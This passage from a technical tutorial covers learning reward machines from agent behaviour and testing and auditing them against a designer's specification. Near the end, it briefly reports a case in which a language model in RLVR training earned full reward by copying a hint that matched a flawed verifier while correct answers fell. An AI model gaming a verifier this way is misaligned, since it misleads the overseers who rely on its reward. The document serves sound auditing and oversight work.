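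"The true one" here means any machine with the true transitions, whatever its states are named. The solver returned six solutions for the first patrol task because the three non-initial states can be named in six ways. The hallway made longer histories necessary because the agent has to cross it between rooms. Reaching the last machine state requires at least the labels A, H, B, H, C instead of A, B, C.

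The learner can stop before the guaranteed length if all remaining candidates are policy-equivalent. This is safe only if the search has allowed as many states as the true machine might have. For example, an agent might patrol the rooms in one order for ten rounds and then reverse direction. A four-state machine would fit six-step histories perfectly because they end before the reversal. The upper bound on the number of states is therefore an assumption about the agent that short histories can't confirm.

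### Learning the labels as well

The 2025 method still needs somebody to label the environment. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (April 2026), Shehab and colleagues remove this requirement by learning the labelling function together with the machine.

The prefix tree policy becomes a history policy, which gives action probabilities after a sequence of environment states instead of a sequence of labels. The SAT formula gets a new variable for each pair of environment state and label, which is true if the state has that label, and a constraint that each state has exactly one label. To find the next machine state, the learner looks up the environment state's label and then the transition for that label. Negative examples work as before, but they are now pairs of paths through the environment.

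On the coffee grid, this would let the learner give the two cells with coffee machines the same label, because the agent's behaviour changes in the same way after it visits either one. The label would only have a name like "label 2", and a person would have to look at the building to find out that it means coffee.

Shehab and colleagues tested the method on two tasks in a 4-by-4 grid where the robot sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell. In the warehouse task, the robot must repeatedly carry goods from one corner to the opposite one while avoiding four dangerous cells. With histories of up to nine steps, the solver returned 12 solutions that differed only in names. All of them gave separate labels to the pickup cell, the drop-off cell and the dangerous cells, and one label to the rest.

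In the patrol task, histories of up to nine steps led to 36 solutions, again identical except for names. There are 36 because the initial machine state and the label of the first cell are fixed, leaving six ways to name the machine states and, for each of these, six ways to name the labels. The method also recovered the correct labels when the rooms were shaped like Tetris pieces.

The guaranteed length for the patrol task is again 256, so nine steps are less than 4% of it. There were 6,895 histories up to length six and about 382,000 up to length nine, so the number grew by a factor of about 3.8 per step. At that rate, there would be about 10^149 histories of up to 256 steps, which would make using histories of the guaranteed length impossible.

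### Choosing which histories to compare

In the patrol task, even nine steps produced about 414 million negative examples, most of them redundant. Shehab and colleagues gave the solver a random sample of 5,000 for each final cell, at most 80,000 in total, and it still found the correct machine.

They also developed an active method that looks for informative pairs instead of collecting all of them:

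1. The learner collects all histories up to a short initial length and finds the machines that fit them.
2. It takes a random sample of these candidates and generates pairs of slightly longer histories that end in the same cell.
3. For each pair, it counts how many sampled candidates assign both histories to the same state and how many assign them to different states. The smaller of the two counts is the pair's score.
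4. It checks how the agent acts after the 250 pairs with the highest scores, and adds those with different behaviour to the negative examples.
5. It removes the candidates that no longer fit, extends the length by one step and repeats the process until only one machine remains, apart from renamings.

Suppose the sample contains 100 candidates. A pair that splits them 50 to 50 scores 50, and a pair that splits them 90 to 10 scores 10. If the agent acts differently after the two members of the evenly split pair, the learner can discard half of the sample. If the agent acts the same way after both, the learner can't discard any candidate, because the agent may act the same way in different machine states.

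In the patrol task, the search began with histories of up to six steps and 1,152 candidates. By length 13, 96.6% of 30 trials had reached the 36 correct solutions with a sample of 200 candidates, compared with 83.3% with a sample of 100. When the learner chose pairs at random, an average of 378 candidates remained at that length.

| Patrol task | All histories up to length 9 | Active selection up to length 13 |
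|---|---|---|
| Histories | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Negative examples | 414 million | 0.292 million |
| Memory for negative examples | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Mean running time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

The active search examined at most 250 pairs at each of seven lengths, or 1,750 in total. These pairs eliminated all the wrong candidates in nearly every trial. Solving the initial problem with histories of up to six steps took about 2,350 seconds of the running time, so the search for better pairs could hardly have made the method much faster.

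The warehouse task started with histories of three steps and more than 150,000 candidates, of which the learner kept 10,000. With a sample of 100 candidates, all 15 trials reached the correct solutions by the time the histories were 12 steps long. Random selection had made no progress by 20 steps.

The stopping rule could fail in other tasks. In the block world with the forbidden stack, several machines fit the behaviour however long the histories are, so a search over four-state machines would never narrow them down to one. Shehab and colleagues suggest stopping when all remaining candidates are policy-equivalent, but haven't yet built a test for this into the algorithm.

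### Real agents and limited data

Both papers assume that the agent's policy is optimal and depends on the history only through the machine state. A real agent may also have habits. Suppose a delivery robot alternates between two corridors because of a quirk in its training. Its behaviour in the same cell then depends on which corridor it used last. The learner would add machine states to record this, treating the habit as part of the task although no reward depends on it.

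Hidden facts about the environment have the same effect. In the building with the key card, the agent acts differently in the hall once it has the card, because it can then open the door. Shehab and colleagues distinguish between memory an agent needs because it can't see everything and memory the task requires. Their method is meant for the second kind, so the observed environment state has to include everything that affects the agent's next move, such as whether it has the card.

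Exact action probabilities are also rarely available. An observer can estimate them by counting actions, but detecting small differences takes a lot of data. To distinguish 27% from 25% by a margin of three standard errors, the observer needs about 8,700 visits to the same cell after each of the two histories. If random variation makes two equal probabilities look different, the learner gets an incorrect negative example and may add a state that doesn't exist. An auditor who can run the agent's policy on made-up histories can avoid this by reading the probabilities directly.

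The journal version of *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) extends the theory to demonstrations by an optimal agent, without direct access to its policy. It also applies the method to a robotic arm with continuous states and to data from experiments with mice. The 2026 method, which also learns the labels, still requires a finite set of environment states and the agent's exact policy.

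Robotics researchers often have only a few demonstrations, so they make stronger assumptions about the task. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, learn a machine from camera recordings of people moving blocks with a simulated robot arm. They assume that important intermediate goals appear in the recordings more often than other situations. A pre-trained neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups similar images. Each group defines a machine state and an event, which occurs when the current image is close enough to the group's most typical image. The learner adds a transition wherever one event follows another in a recording.

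One demonstration was enough for stacking three blocks in a fixed order, but placing three blocks in any order required six, one for each possible order. Four blocks would need at least 12, because there are 12 ways to choose the first block and then the second, and each demonstration shows only one of them. If no demonstration shows a transition, the inferred machine lacks it, even though the designer may be happy with that order.

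The threshold for "close enough" also needs tuning. If it is too loose, one image can trigger several events, and the machine would have to be in several states at once.

A more basic limitation is that each event leads to the same machine state, whatever came before it. This works for blocks, because the current image shows which ones are already in place. It would fail in the coffee task if a demonstrator walked through the office on the way to the coffee machine and that visit looked the same on camera as the later one with coffee. The machine would then reach its goal state on the first visit, before the agent had any coffee.

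Baert and colleagues choose the rewards themselves rather than inferring them from the demonstrations. They set a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and add shaping to make training easier. With γ = 0.9, moving from two transitions away from the goal to one earns 0, staying two transitions away earns −0.081, and reaching the goal earns 1. Shaping doesn't change the optimal behaviour, so they can choose these numbers for convenience, and an auditor shouldn't read them as what the demonstrators cared about.

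Demonstrations can also indicate which permitted routes a demonstrator prefers. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) learn automata with transition probabilities to capture both the structure of a task and the experts' preferences. If a demonstrator places the red block first in eight of ten recordings, such an automaton can give that transition a probability of 80%. The demonstrator may have preferred that order, but may also just have found the red block easier to reach.

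## Testing whether the learned machine is right

L* needs a teacher that answers every equivalence query with "yes" or a counterexample. No environment can do this, because environments only return rewards for the episodes an agent runs. One episode can refute a hypothesis, but no number of episodes can prove it correct. For example, H1, the two-state machine that L* first proposed for the coffee task, reproduced every reward observed until then but wrongly predicted rewards for deliveries after a breakage or an earlier delivery.

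*Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) points out that for any finite set of tests, one can construct a machine that agrees with the hypothesis on every test but differs from it elsewhere. If the longest test has m events, for example, the machine can copy the hypothesis for m events and then give a reward of 100 for the next one. To guarantee that the hypothesis is right, one therefore has to assume something about the true machine or about the episodes that matter.

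### Conformance testing

Engineers use conformance testing to check whether a device behaves like its specification. They compute input sequences from the specification, run them on the device and compare the outputs with those the specification predicts. Here the hypothesis is the specification and the running reward function is the device. The classic technique is the W-method, which *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) credits to Chow and Vasilevskii.

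The tester chooses a number k and assumes that the true machine has at most k more states than the hypothesis. Each test then has three parts:

1. an access sequence, which takes the hypothesis to one of its states;
2. any sequence of up to k + 1 labels;
3. a suffix that helps to distinguish the states of the hypothesis.

The test suite contains every combination of these parts. The access sequences must reach every state and include the empty sequence ε. For any two states, there must be at least one suffix that produces different rewards when run from each.

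H1 has the access sequences ε and c. The suffix o is enough, because it earns 0 from the start state and 1 from the state with coffee. If k is 0, the middle part is either empty or a single label, which gives 2 × 4 = 8 tests:

| Access sequence | Middle empty | Middle c | Middle o | Middle d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | o | co | oo | do |
| c | co | cco | coo | cdo |

H1 passes all eight tests. This proves that no other machine with at most two states fits, but the true machine has three states. The tests also add no information, because they are the o column of the observation table that L* used to build H1. After a run of L*, a suite therefore adds information only if it allows for at least one extra state.

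If k is 1, the middle part can have up to two labels, so there are 2 × (1 + 3 + 9) = 26 tests. Without duplicates, 22 remain, and 15 of these are new to L*. Three of them expose the error:

| Test | Access, middle, suffix | H1 predicts | The task gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| dco | ε, dc, o | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| coco | c, oc, o | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| cdco | c, dc, o | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

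L* can use any of the three as its counterexample.

### Why passing the tests is enough

*Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) presents the proof in two steps, shown here for H1 and k = 1.

The event o earns 0 at the start and 1 after c, so ε and c lead to two different states of the true machine. If the true machine has at most three states, at most one is still missing. The agent can reach it from one of the two known states with a single label, since otherwise it could never reach it. In the coffee task, the missing state is u2, and the label d leads to it from the start.

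The tester can now reach every state of the true machine. From each state, the suite tries every label, followed by the suffix o. The reward for the label shows whether H1 predicts the right output, and the reward for o shows whether the label leads to the right next state. If all the rewards match H1's predictions, the two machines give the same reward at the first step of any episode, then at the second, and so on for any length.

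With k missing states, the tester may need up to k labels to reach the last one and one more to test what happens there, so the middle part has up to k + 1 labels.

The proof uses the limit on the number of states only to show that every state lies within k labels of an access sequence. The same suite therefore proves equivalence for larger machines whose states all lie within that distance.

### How quickly the suite grows

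*Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) describes the size of such suites as generally polynomial in the size of the hypothesis but exponential in the number of extra states. For a two-state hypothesis with a single suffix, such as H1, the numbers before removing duplicates are:

| Extra states allowed | 3 labels | 9 labels | 1,024 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 | 2,050 |
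| 1 | 26 | 182 | About 2.1 million |
| 2 | 80 | 1,640 | About 2.1 billion |
| 5 | 2,186 | About 1.2 million | About 2.3 × 10^18 |

The three columns correspond to the coffee task, the nine labels that occur on the office grid of Parac and colleagues, and all combinations of ten yes-or-no events. Later methods often need fewer tests in experiments, but according to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), they don't improve on the W-method in the worst case.

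A tester who sets k too low can miss a hidden reward. Suppose a bug in the reward code for the coffee task gives the agent a reward of 1 for breaking five more decorations in a row after it has delivered the coffee or broken a decoration. The true machine needs four extra states to count the five breaks, so it has seven. A tester who has inferred the ordinary three-state machine uses the access sequences ε, c and d and the suffixes o and co. With k = 3, the suite has 726 tests, and the inferred machine passes them all because none breaks more than four further decorations in a row. With k = 4, the suite has 2,184 tests and exposes the bug.

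The auditor can sometimes get the limit from the designer. If the reward code stores only three yes-or-no flags about the past, the true machine has at most 2³ = 8 states. The suite for the three-state hypothesis must then allow five extra states, which takes 6,558 tests. Without such information, the auditor can increase k until the budget runs out and report the last value with the result.

### Smaller suites

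Kruger and colleagues reduce the number of tests by using fewer labels in the middle part of each test. Their example is a vending machine with four inputs: coffee, espresso, tea and a one-euro coin. The full suite for one hypothesis with k = 2 has 112 tests. Espresso and tea never change the state in this hypothesis, and leaving them out of the middle part reduces the suite to 12 tests, one of which is still a counterexample.

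This is risky because an input that seems irrelevant in the hypothesis may matter in the true machine. One of their rules targets inputs that, in the hypothesis, always either change nothing or lead to a state that the machine never leaves. In the coffee example, d is such an input because it always leads to u2. The rule would allow d only in the last two positions of the middle part, so no test would break more than two further decorations in a row after reaching u2, and the reduced suite would miss the bug for every k.

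Kruger and colleagues acknowledge that a tester can't check these assumptions on a black box. They combine several reduced suites and let an algorithm favour those that have found counterexamples before. This let them learn models of large industrial systems that earlier methods could not handle, but helped little with small and medium-sized ones. An auditor can use the reduced suites to look for errors quickly, but still needs the full suite for a proof that assumes only the limit on states.

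*Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) proposes a more cautious reduction. It groups the inputs into classes and uses only one input from each class to reach possible extra states, but still checks the transitions for every input. If the 1,024 labels in the table fell into four classes, the suite for one extra state would shrink from about 2.1 million tests to 2 × 5 × 1,025 = 10,250. The auditor would have to justify the classes, for example by using the reward code.

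When even a reduced suite is too large, the tester can draw tests of the same three-part shape at random, but passing them no longer proves that the learned machine is right. LearnLib, a software library for automata learning, includes a randomised W-method of this kind.

### Running the tests in an environment

For an agent, every test is a membership query and has all the difficulties described for L*. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, the agent needs 50 attempts on average to complete the 15 new tests for H1.

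Nine of the 15 tests break a decoration. The other six are harmless and include coco, which exposes the error in H1, so an auditor who runs those six first will find the error without doing any damage.

The agent may be unable to run some tests. For example, in the building where it can reach the office only through the coffee location, it can't produce o, oo or do. The auditor shouldn't count these tests as passed. The proof relies on trying every suffix after every access sequence, so without these tests it can fail even for attainable sequences. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* studies this problem for systems on which the tester can run only some input sequences.

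Random rewards or transitions also make testing harder, because one run of the machine yields only one draw from a distribution. An auditor would have to repeat each test many times and compare frequencies, so the result would again be statistical. Kocsis and colleagues extend the W-method beyond deterministic machines and derive complete test suites for non-deterministic automata and for automata with integer weights, but their theory compares the exact outputs of two automata rather than their distributions.

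### Testing random episodes

A tester who doesn't know an upper bound on the number of states can run random episodes instead. The tester uses the same method, such as a fixed policy, to generate n independent episodes. If the hypothesis predicts a wrong reward in a fraction p of such episodes, the probability that all n episodes agree with it is (1 − p)^n.

For p = 1% and n = 300, this probability is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. If 300 episodes contain no counterexample, the tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1%. The 95% describes the testing procedure, which would pass a hypothesis with a higher error rate less than 5% of the time. In general, n episodes without a counterexample give an upper bound of about 3/n on the error rate at this confidence level.

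Learning theorists call such a guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Probably" refers to the 95% confidence, and "approximately" to the 1% error rate.

Suppose the tester in the coffee task can produce any label sequence and builds each test from ten random events, with c, o and d equally likely. The reward for the five further decorations turns up in about 1.2% of these sequences, so 300 tests have about a 97% chance of finding the bug. The W-method needed up to 2,184 tests, but it was certain to find the bug.

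If the bug required ten further decorations in a row instead of five, it would appear in only about 1 in 10,000 random sequences of 20 events. A test with 300 sequences would miss it about 97% of the time. To find it with 95% probability, the tester would need about 30,000 sequences, still far fewer than the 531,438 tests the W-method requires for nine extra states.

The guarantee also doesn't limit the size of an error. A machine that is wrong in 1 of 10,000 episodes may be off by 0.1 or by 1,000.

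### The guarantee covers one distribution of episodes

An error rate depends on how the episodes are generated. H1 predicts at least one wrong reward in about 59% of random sequences of ten events. But if a trained agent fetches coffee, delivers it and then ends the episode, H1 is right every time. Three hundred such episodes would support the claim that the error rate is at most 1%, but that claim would be true only for episodes that end after the first delivery.

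An auditor should therefore choose a distribution that includes the behaviour that matters, such as breaking decorations, and report it with the error rate. The distribution must stay the same during the test, which rules out episodes from an agent that is still learning, because its policy changes from one episode to the next. The test episodes must also be new, because a learner that fits its data exactly will always be right about the episodes it learned from.

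Random label sequences are hard to generate in a real environment. A random policy is easier to run, but it chooses only the actions, and the labels depend on where the agent ends up. If the office is far from the coffee machine, most random episodes will contain no delivery.

### Angluin's correction for repeated tests

A learner often tests several hypotheses before one passes. If each bad hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing its test, and the learner proposes five bad ones in a row, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%.

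Dana Angluin's solution is to make each test stricter than the last. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* gives her formula for the number of samples in the i-th test:

q_i = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2), rounded up.

Here ε is the tolerated error rate, not the empty sequence, and δ is the tolerated probability of accepting a hypothesis with a higher error rate than ε. With this many samples, such a hypothesis passes the i-th test with probability at most δ/2^i. The sum δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … is at most δ, however many hypotheses the learner tests.

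For an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, the first three tests need 369, 439 and 508 episodes, and the tenth needs 993. L* makes at most three equivalence queries for the three-state coffee machine, so the tests in the whole run need at most 1,316 episodes. The correction adds a modest number of episodes, with each test needing about 69 more than the previous one.

*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* proves the same guarantee for its learner REMAP, which compares label sequences instead of observing their rewards. REMAP can need more equivalence queries than L* because comparisons don't reveal the rewards' numerical values. It needs at most n + r − 1 equivalence queries for a machine with n states and r different outputs, where the outputs are attached to the states.

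In experiments, REMAP learned the reward machines for four office tasks and ten crafting tasks, with 100 runs each. For each test sequence, the teacher drew a random length and then random labels. With more samples per equivalence query, the share of runs that ended with the right machine approached 100%, and the reward lost by using the learned machine approached zero.

"The right machine" here means one that correctly classified every sequence in a separate test set, which is itself a statistical check. The experiments confirm that more sampling helps, but because the teacher knew the true machine and could look up the answer for any sequence, the experiments don't show how many episodes an agent would have to run to produce those sequences.

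### Continued use of the hypothesis

Many reinforcement-learning methods, including JIRP and AFRAI-RL, have no separate test. The agent uses the hypothesis until a reward contradicts it. In the published pseudocode for AFRAI-RL, the loop that answers an equivalence query ends only when the agent finds a counterexample, so the answer is never "yes".

Rens and colleagues assume that such an agent knows the environment's transition probabilities, can reset at any time and aims to maximise its average reward per step. From the hypothesis, the agent computes the best strategy and the average reward this strategy should earn. They prove that if the agent then follows the strategy forever, it will, with probability 1, either earn that average in the long run or find a counterexample.

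The proof combines the environment state, the true machine state and the hypothesis state into a single state. It also adds a special state, which the agent enters at the first wrong prediction and never leaves. In the long run, the agent must end up either in this special state or in a set of combined states that it never leaves and in which the hypothesis predicts every reward correctly. In the second case, the agent earns exactly what the hypothesis predicted.

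An agent that uses H1 will soon find the counterexample coco. But suppose the hypothesis has the correct c and o columns and a wrong d column, in which breaking a decoration has no effect. The agent's best strategy is then to fetch coffee, deliver it and reset. It can do this forever, earning the average reward the hypothesis predicts, without finding out how a breakage affects later deliveries.

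The bug with the five decorations is an even clearer case. The three-state machine predicts no reward for breaking decorations, so the agent doesn't break them and never receives the hidden reward. The theorem guarantees the average reward that the machine predicts, which may be lower than the best possible average. If an auditor watches an agent for a year and it earns what its machine predicts, the auditor has evidence about the agent's usual path but none about the branches it avoids.

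### An expert's estimate as an alarm

Rens and colleagues partly correct this by having a domain expert state an average reward that the agent should be able to reach. If the best average reward under the hypothesis is lower, the hypothesis must be wrong, and the agent acts at random until it finds a counterexample. They prove that if the expert's number is not above the true optimum, the learner will eventually propose a hypothesis whose best average reward is at least that number.

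In their experiments, they set the number somewhat below the best possible average:

| Task | Expert's number | Best possible average |
|---|---|---|
| Treasure | 9 | 9.884 |
| Office | 0.3 | 0.383 |
| Cube | 0.15 | 0.1624 |

In the cube task, the first hypothesis predicted a value below 0.15. The agent switched to random actions, soon found a counterexample and then learned the correct machine. If the expert's number were too high, the agent would keep looking for counterexamples even after finding the right machine.

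The alarm detects only errors that lower the predicted average below the expert's number. An expert who doesn't know about the reward for broken decorations has no reason to set the number high enough to reveal that the reward is missing.

### Random play with resets

Rens and colleagues prove a stronger result for the random phase. If the agent chooses uniformly among all its actions, including the reset, it finds a counterexample with probability 1 whenever one exists. Wherever the agent is, the chance that it resets and then takes exactly the actions that lead to the error is at least some fixed positive value, so it will eventually do this.

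Rens and colleagues state the result for any hypothesis that is not equivalent to the true machine, but it holds only if the two differ on an attainable label sequence. In the building with one door, for example, random play will never produce a counterexample to the machine that ignores coffee.

The result also sets no limit on how long the agent may take to find a counterexample. On the coffee grid, one route to the counterexample coco takes ten moves. The agent steps left to the coffee machine, back, and down two cells to the office, then walks up two cells and does the same again. The agent chooses among four moves and a reset, so the chance that it takes exactly these ten moves after a reset is (1/5)^10, or about 1 in 9.8 million. Many other routes also lead to a counterexample, so the actual wait is shorter. But longer counterexamples quickly become very rare, because an episode lasts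 50 moves without a reset only about once in 70,000 attempts.

A million random steps without a counterexample therefore don't prove by themselves that the learned machine is right. To get a guarantee from them, the tester needs either a lower bound on how often an error would appear, which requires assumptions about the true machine, or a PAC guarantee for this distribution of episodes.

The guarantees that Xu and colleagues prove for JIRP and AFRAI-RL hold only in the limit, so nobody watching either algorithm can tell whether it has already found the right machine.

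### Held-out traces

An auditor who has only a log can hold out part of it, learn a machine from the rest and compare the machine's predictions with the held-out traces. If the episodes are independent and come from one fixed distribution, and the auditor hasn't used the held-out traces in any other way, this is the same as testing random episodes. For example, if the machine predicts 300 held-out traces without an error, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most 1%.

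Held-out traces can't make up for a log with little variety. If a log contains 10,000 copies of the trace co/01 and nothing else, the one-state machine that rewards every office visit predicts all the held-out traces correctly. The auditor should also count the different label sequences in the held-out part.

Holding out whole groups of traces can be more informative than holding out a random selection. The auditor could learn the machine from all episodes with at most one delivery and test it on those with two. If the machine fails, it doesn't capture enough about what happens after a delivery. If it passes, it has correctly predicted rewards in a situation that the training data didn't show directly. The 1% guarantee no longer applies, because the two groups come from different distributions.

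A failed test is a counterexample, and the learner should use it to build the next machine. That machine then depends on part of the held-out data, so the auditor needs new traces to test it. If the cycle repeats, the auditor also needs to apply Angluin's correction.

### Repeated inference from resampled data

The auditor can also check whether the machine depends on a few traces. The auditor draws N traces at random from a log of N, putting each one back before drawing the next, so the new log contains some traces several times and others not at all. The auditor then runs the learner on many such logs and compares the resulting machines.

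Two machines should be compared by their predictions, because their state names and diagrams can differ even when they behave the same. Comparing two known machines is easy, unlike comparing a machine with an environment. A program runs both machines side by side from their initial states and visits every pair of states they can reach together. For machines with three and four states, there are at most 12 pairs. The machines are equivalent if they give the same reward for every label in every pair.

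A trace that occurs only once in a large log is missing from about 37% of the resampled logs. So if about a third of the machines differ from the rest on a transition, that transition may depend on a single episode. The auditor can find that episode, check it for logging errors and try to repeat it.

Resampling is especially useful when some records are wrong. In the earlier logging-error example, the false trace oco/000 forced the smallest machine to have four states. Any resampled log without this trace fits a machine with at most three, so the fourth state appears in some of the learned machines but not others. This variation shows the auditor where to look.

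But disagreement doesn't mean that the original machine is wrong. RPNI learned the complete coffee table from a characteristic sample of seven traces. If the auditor resamples these traces, only 0.6% of the new logs will contain all seven, and the rest will lack some of the evidence. Agreement doesn't prove the machine right either, since the 10,000 identical deliveries produce the same wrong one-state machine in every resampled log.

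### Comparison of the methods

| Method | Assumption | Cost | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| W-method | The true machine has at most k extra states, rewards are deterministic and every test is possible | Grows exponentially with k | The machine is right on every label sequence |
| W-method with fewer labels in the middle part | Also, the omitted labels aren't needed to reach extra states | Often far fewer tests | The machine is right if both assumptions hold |
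| Random episodes | Independent new episodes from a fixed distribution | About 3/p episodes for an error rate of p at 95% confidence, more for repeated tests | Errors are rare in episodes of this kind |
| Following the hypothesis's best strategy | A known environment and a reliable reset | Little beyond normal use | No error has appeared on the agent's usual path so far |
| Random play with resets | A reliable reset | No upper limit on the waiting time | No proof at any finite time, though an attainable error will eventually appear |
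| Held-out traces | The held-out traces are independent, from a fixed distribution and otherwise unused | Part of the log is unavailable for learning | Errors are rare in episodes like those in the log |
| Resampled logs | The log covers the important branches | One inference for each resampled log | The result doesn't depend on a few traces, but it may still be wrong |

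## Using an inferred machine in an audit

An inferred machine predicts a reward for every label sequence. An auditor can compare these predictions with what the designer intended and let the running reward function settle any disagreement. The audit has eight steps:

1. Choose the question, because it determines which data the audit needs.
2. Fix the events without relying on the party under audit.
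3. Infer a machine.
4. Test it on new label sequences.
5. Mark each transition with the number of traces that support it, and treat transitions without any as unknown.
6. Compare the machine with the intended specification.
7. Replay every disagreement.
8. Report the assumptions together with the verdict.

### The question and the events

A narrow question is easier to answer than a broad one. Whether the agent can earn anything after breaking a decoration depends only on what happens after d, while what the agent is rewarded for depends on all nine cells of the table for the coffee task. Both questions are about the reward, so the auditor needs traces that include rewards. If only the agent's behaviour is available, the rewards in the inferred machine are partly arbitrary, and the auditor should compare the behaviour that the two machines predict.

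Whoever chooses the events can hide a fault by leaving one out. Suppose the company that built a delivery robot supplies a detector for c and o but not for d. If its trained robot never breaks a decoration, no traces clash, and the learner returns a machine that looks complete but has no column for d. The auditor should list the events before seeing the log, using the task description and the kinds of damage that could occur, and run a separate detector on the raw recordings. The company could also leave out unfavorable episodes, so the auditor also needs a way to check that the log is complete, such as consecutive episode numbers.

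*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to choose the events. The study recorded 20 runs of a hacking agent on each of 12 vulnerable computers, and the model sorted the agent's commands and the computers' replies into categories. The same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, also controlled the agent. This is a reasonable way to explore an agent's strategies, but in an audit, the audited model would determine which of its own actions count as the same.

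### Evidence for each transition

RPNI learns the complete coffee table from seven traces, which don't support all its cells equally. The table below shows how many traces use each cell and, in brackets, how many of those continue after using it.

| State | c | o | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | 6 (6) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| u1 | 1 (1) | 5 (3) | 1 (1) |
| u2 | 5 (5) | 5 (1) | 1 (1) |

A trace that ends with a transition shows the reward but not where the transition leads. Five traces show that a delivery earns a reward of 1, but only three contain evidence about what comes next. Five of the nine cells each depend on a single trace, so the auditor should repeat those traces first.

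*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez et al., 2026) builds machines from the logs of language-model agents and usually drops transitions that occur only once. Dropping them simplifies a summary of typical behaviour, but here it would delete five cells, including the whole d column. An audit should keep rare transitions and mark them as weakly supported.

Cho and colleagues also calculate how many traces are enough to see every transition. If the traces are independent and each of the r transitions appears in a trace with probability at least p, then (1/p) · ln(r/δ) traces contain all of them with probability at least 1 − δ. For the nine coffee transitions, with p = 1% and δ = 5%, this gives 520 traces. If the agent never breaks a decoration, p is 0 and no number of traces is enough.

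An inferred machine can wrongly merge two states even when each of its transitions occurs in many traces. L* built H1, its first two-state hypothesis for the coffee task, from 21 label sequences, and each of H1's six transitions occurs in at least four of them. H1 is still wrong, because none of the sequences continues for more than one event after a breakage at the start. So the auditor should also record how far the traces continue after each transition.

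### Comparing the intended and inferred machines

Suppose the table for the coffee task is the designer's specification and the auditor has inferred H1. A program runs the two machines side by side, as in the comparison of resampled machines, and tries shorter sequences first. Each cell below gives the next pair of states, along with both rewards if either is nonzero.

| Pair (specification, H1) | c | o | d |
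|---|---|---|---|
| (u0, A), start | (u1, B) | (u0, A) | (u2, A) |
| (u1, B) | (u1, B) | (u2, A), both give 1 | (u2, A) |
| (u2, A) | (u2, B) | (u2, A) | (u2, A) |
| (u2, B) | (u2, B) | (u2, A), specification 0, H1 1 | (u2, A) |

The machines differ in a single cell, for o in the pair (u2, B). The shortest route to that pair is d, c, so the shortest sequence on which the machines differ is dco.

The auditor now has an agent produce dco in the environment. If the rewards are 0, 0, 0, the inference was wrong, and the learner can use dco as a counterexample. If they are 0, 0, 1, H1 predicted the rewards for this sequence correctly and the reward has a flaw, because the agent can break a decoration and still earn 1 for the next delivery. The designer then has to change the reward, or relax the specification if it was too strict. With any other rewards, both machines are wrong. The auditor should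 also check the raw recording, because the same flaw would seem to appear if the detector labeled an undamaged decoration as broken.

One disagreement between the machines can come from several different faults in the reward. The sequences co and cd also lead to (u2, A), so coco and cdco end in the same cell as dco. If the reward function rewarded second deliveries but not deliveries after a breakage, dco would receive no reward, but coco would expose the fault. The auditor should therefore replay all three sequences.

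If the environment can't produce the shortest disagreement, the program can track the environment's state along with the two machine states, so that the search returns the shortest disagreement an agent can reach. On the coffee grid, this gives at most 108 × 3 × 2 = 648 combinations.

The comparison can't reveal a fault that neither machine contains, such as the bug that pays for five further broken decorations.

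### Checking individual rules

An auditor without a complete specification can still check rules that the reward should obey. Engineers write these rules in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" to ordinary logic, and test them with a program called a model checker. The rule "no reward after d" becomes "always, if d occurs, the reward is 0 from then on".

To check this rule, the program runs the inferred machine alongside a two-state monitor that records whether d has occurred, and looks for a positive reward in the state "d has occurred". For H1, it finds the violation dco. H1 also violates the rule "at most one reward per episode", and the shortest violation is coco. H1 satisfies the rule "no reward without an earlier pick-up", and the coffee table satisfies all three rules.

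Missing transitions make some answers uncertain. If the log contains only c and o, the program should allow every possible next state and reward for d. Since d might lead back to u0, from which the agent can still earn 1, the program should answer "unknown" when checking the rule "no reward after d". If the learner had filled the missing cells with a sink state, the program would have reported that the rule holds.

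### What a correct machine leaves open

Even a perfect reconstruction of the reward doesn't show whether it matches the designer's intent. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a small language model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier, the program that computed the reward, checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the correct last two digits, so copying the hint earned the full reward. During training, the reward rose while the share of correct responses fell. An inferred machine could reproduce this verifier exactly, but an auditor would still need the task description to know that the other digits matter.

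The specification therefore has to come from outside the reward. Language models may help to write it. *RM-VLM* (2026) produces reward machines from task descriptions in natural language, and *ARM-FM* (2025) produces them using foundation models, which are large pre-trained models. The designer would still have to check the result, since an error in the specification produces false disagreements and can hide real ones.

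A correct machine also doesn't show what the agent has learned. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained recurrent networks to steer automata whose current state they couldn't see. The network chose about half of the symbols, the environment chose the rest at random, and the network received a reward of 1 if the automaton ended in an accepting state. Allchin then tested whether a simple classifier could read the automaton's state from the network's internal activity.

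The final test included 103 permutation automata, in which no symbol leads from two different states to the same next state. For 86 of them, the classifier failed to recover the state well enough. Most agents on those 86 automata also earned little reward, and agents rarely earned high reward without knowing the state. An agent that earns high reward in tasks like these has therefore probably learned the state, but the reward doesn't prove it. The coffee machine isn't a permutation automaton, because d leads to u2 from every state, but Allchin found that agents can fail on other automata too.

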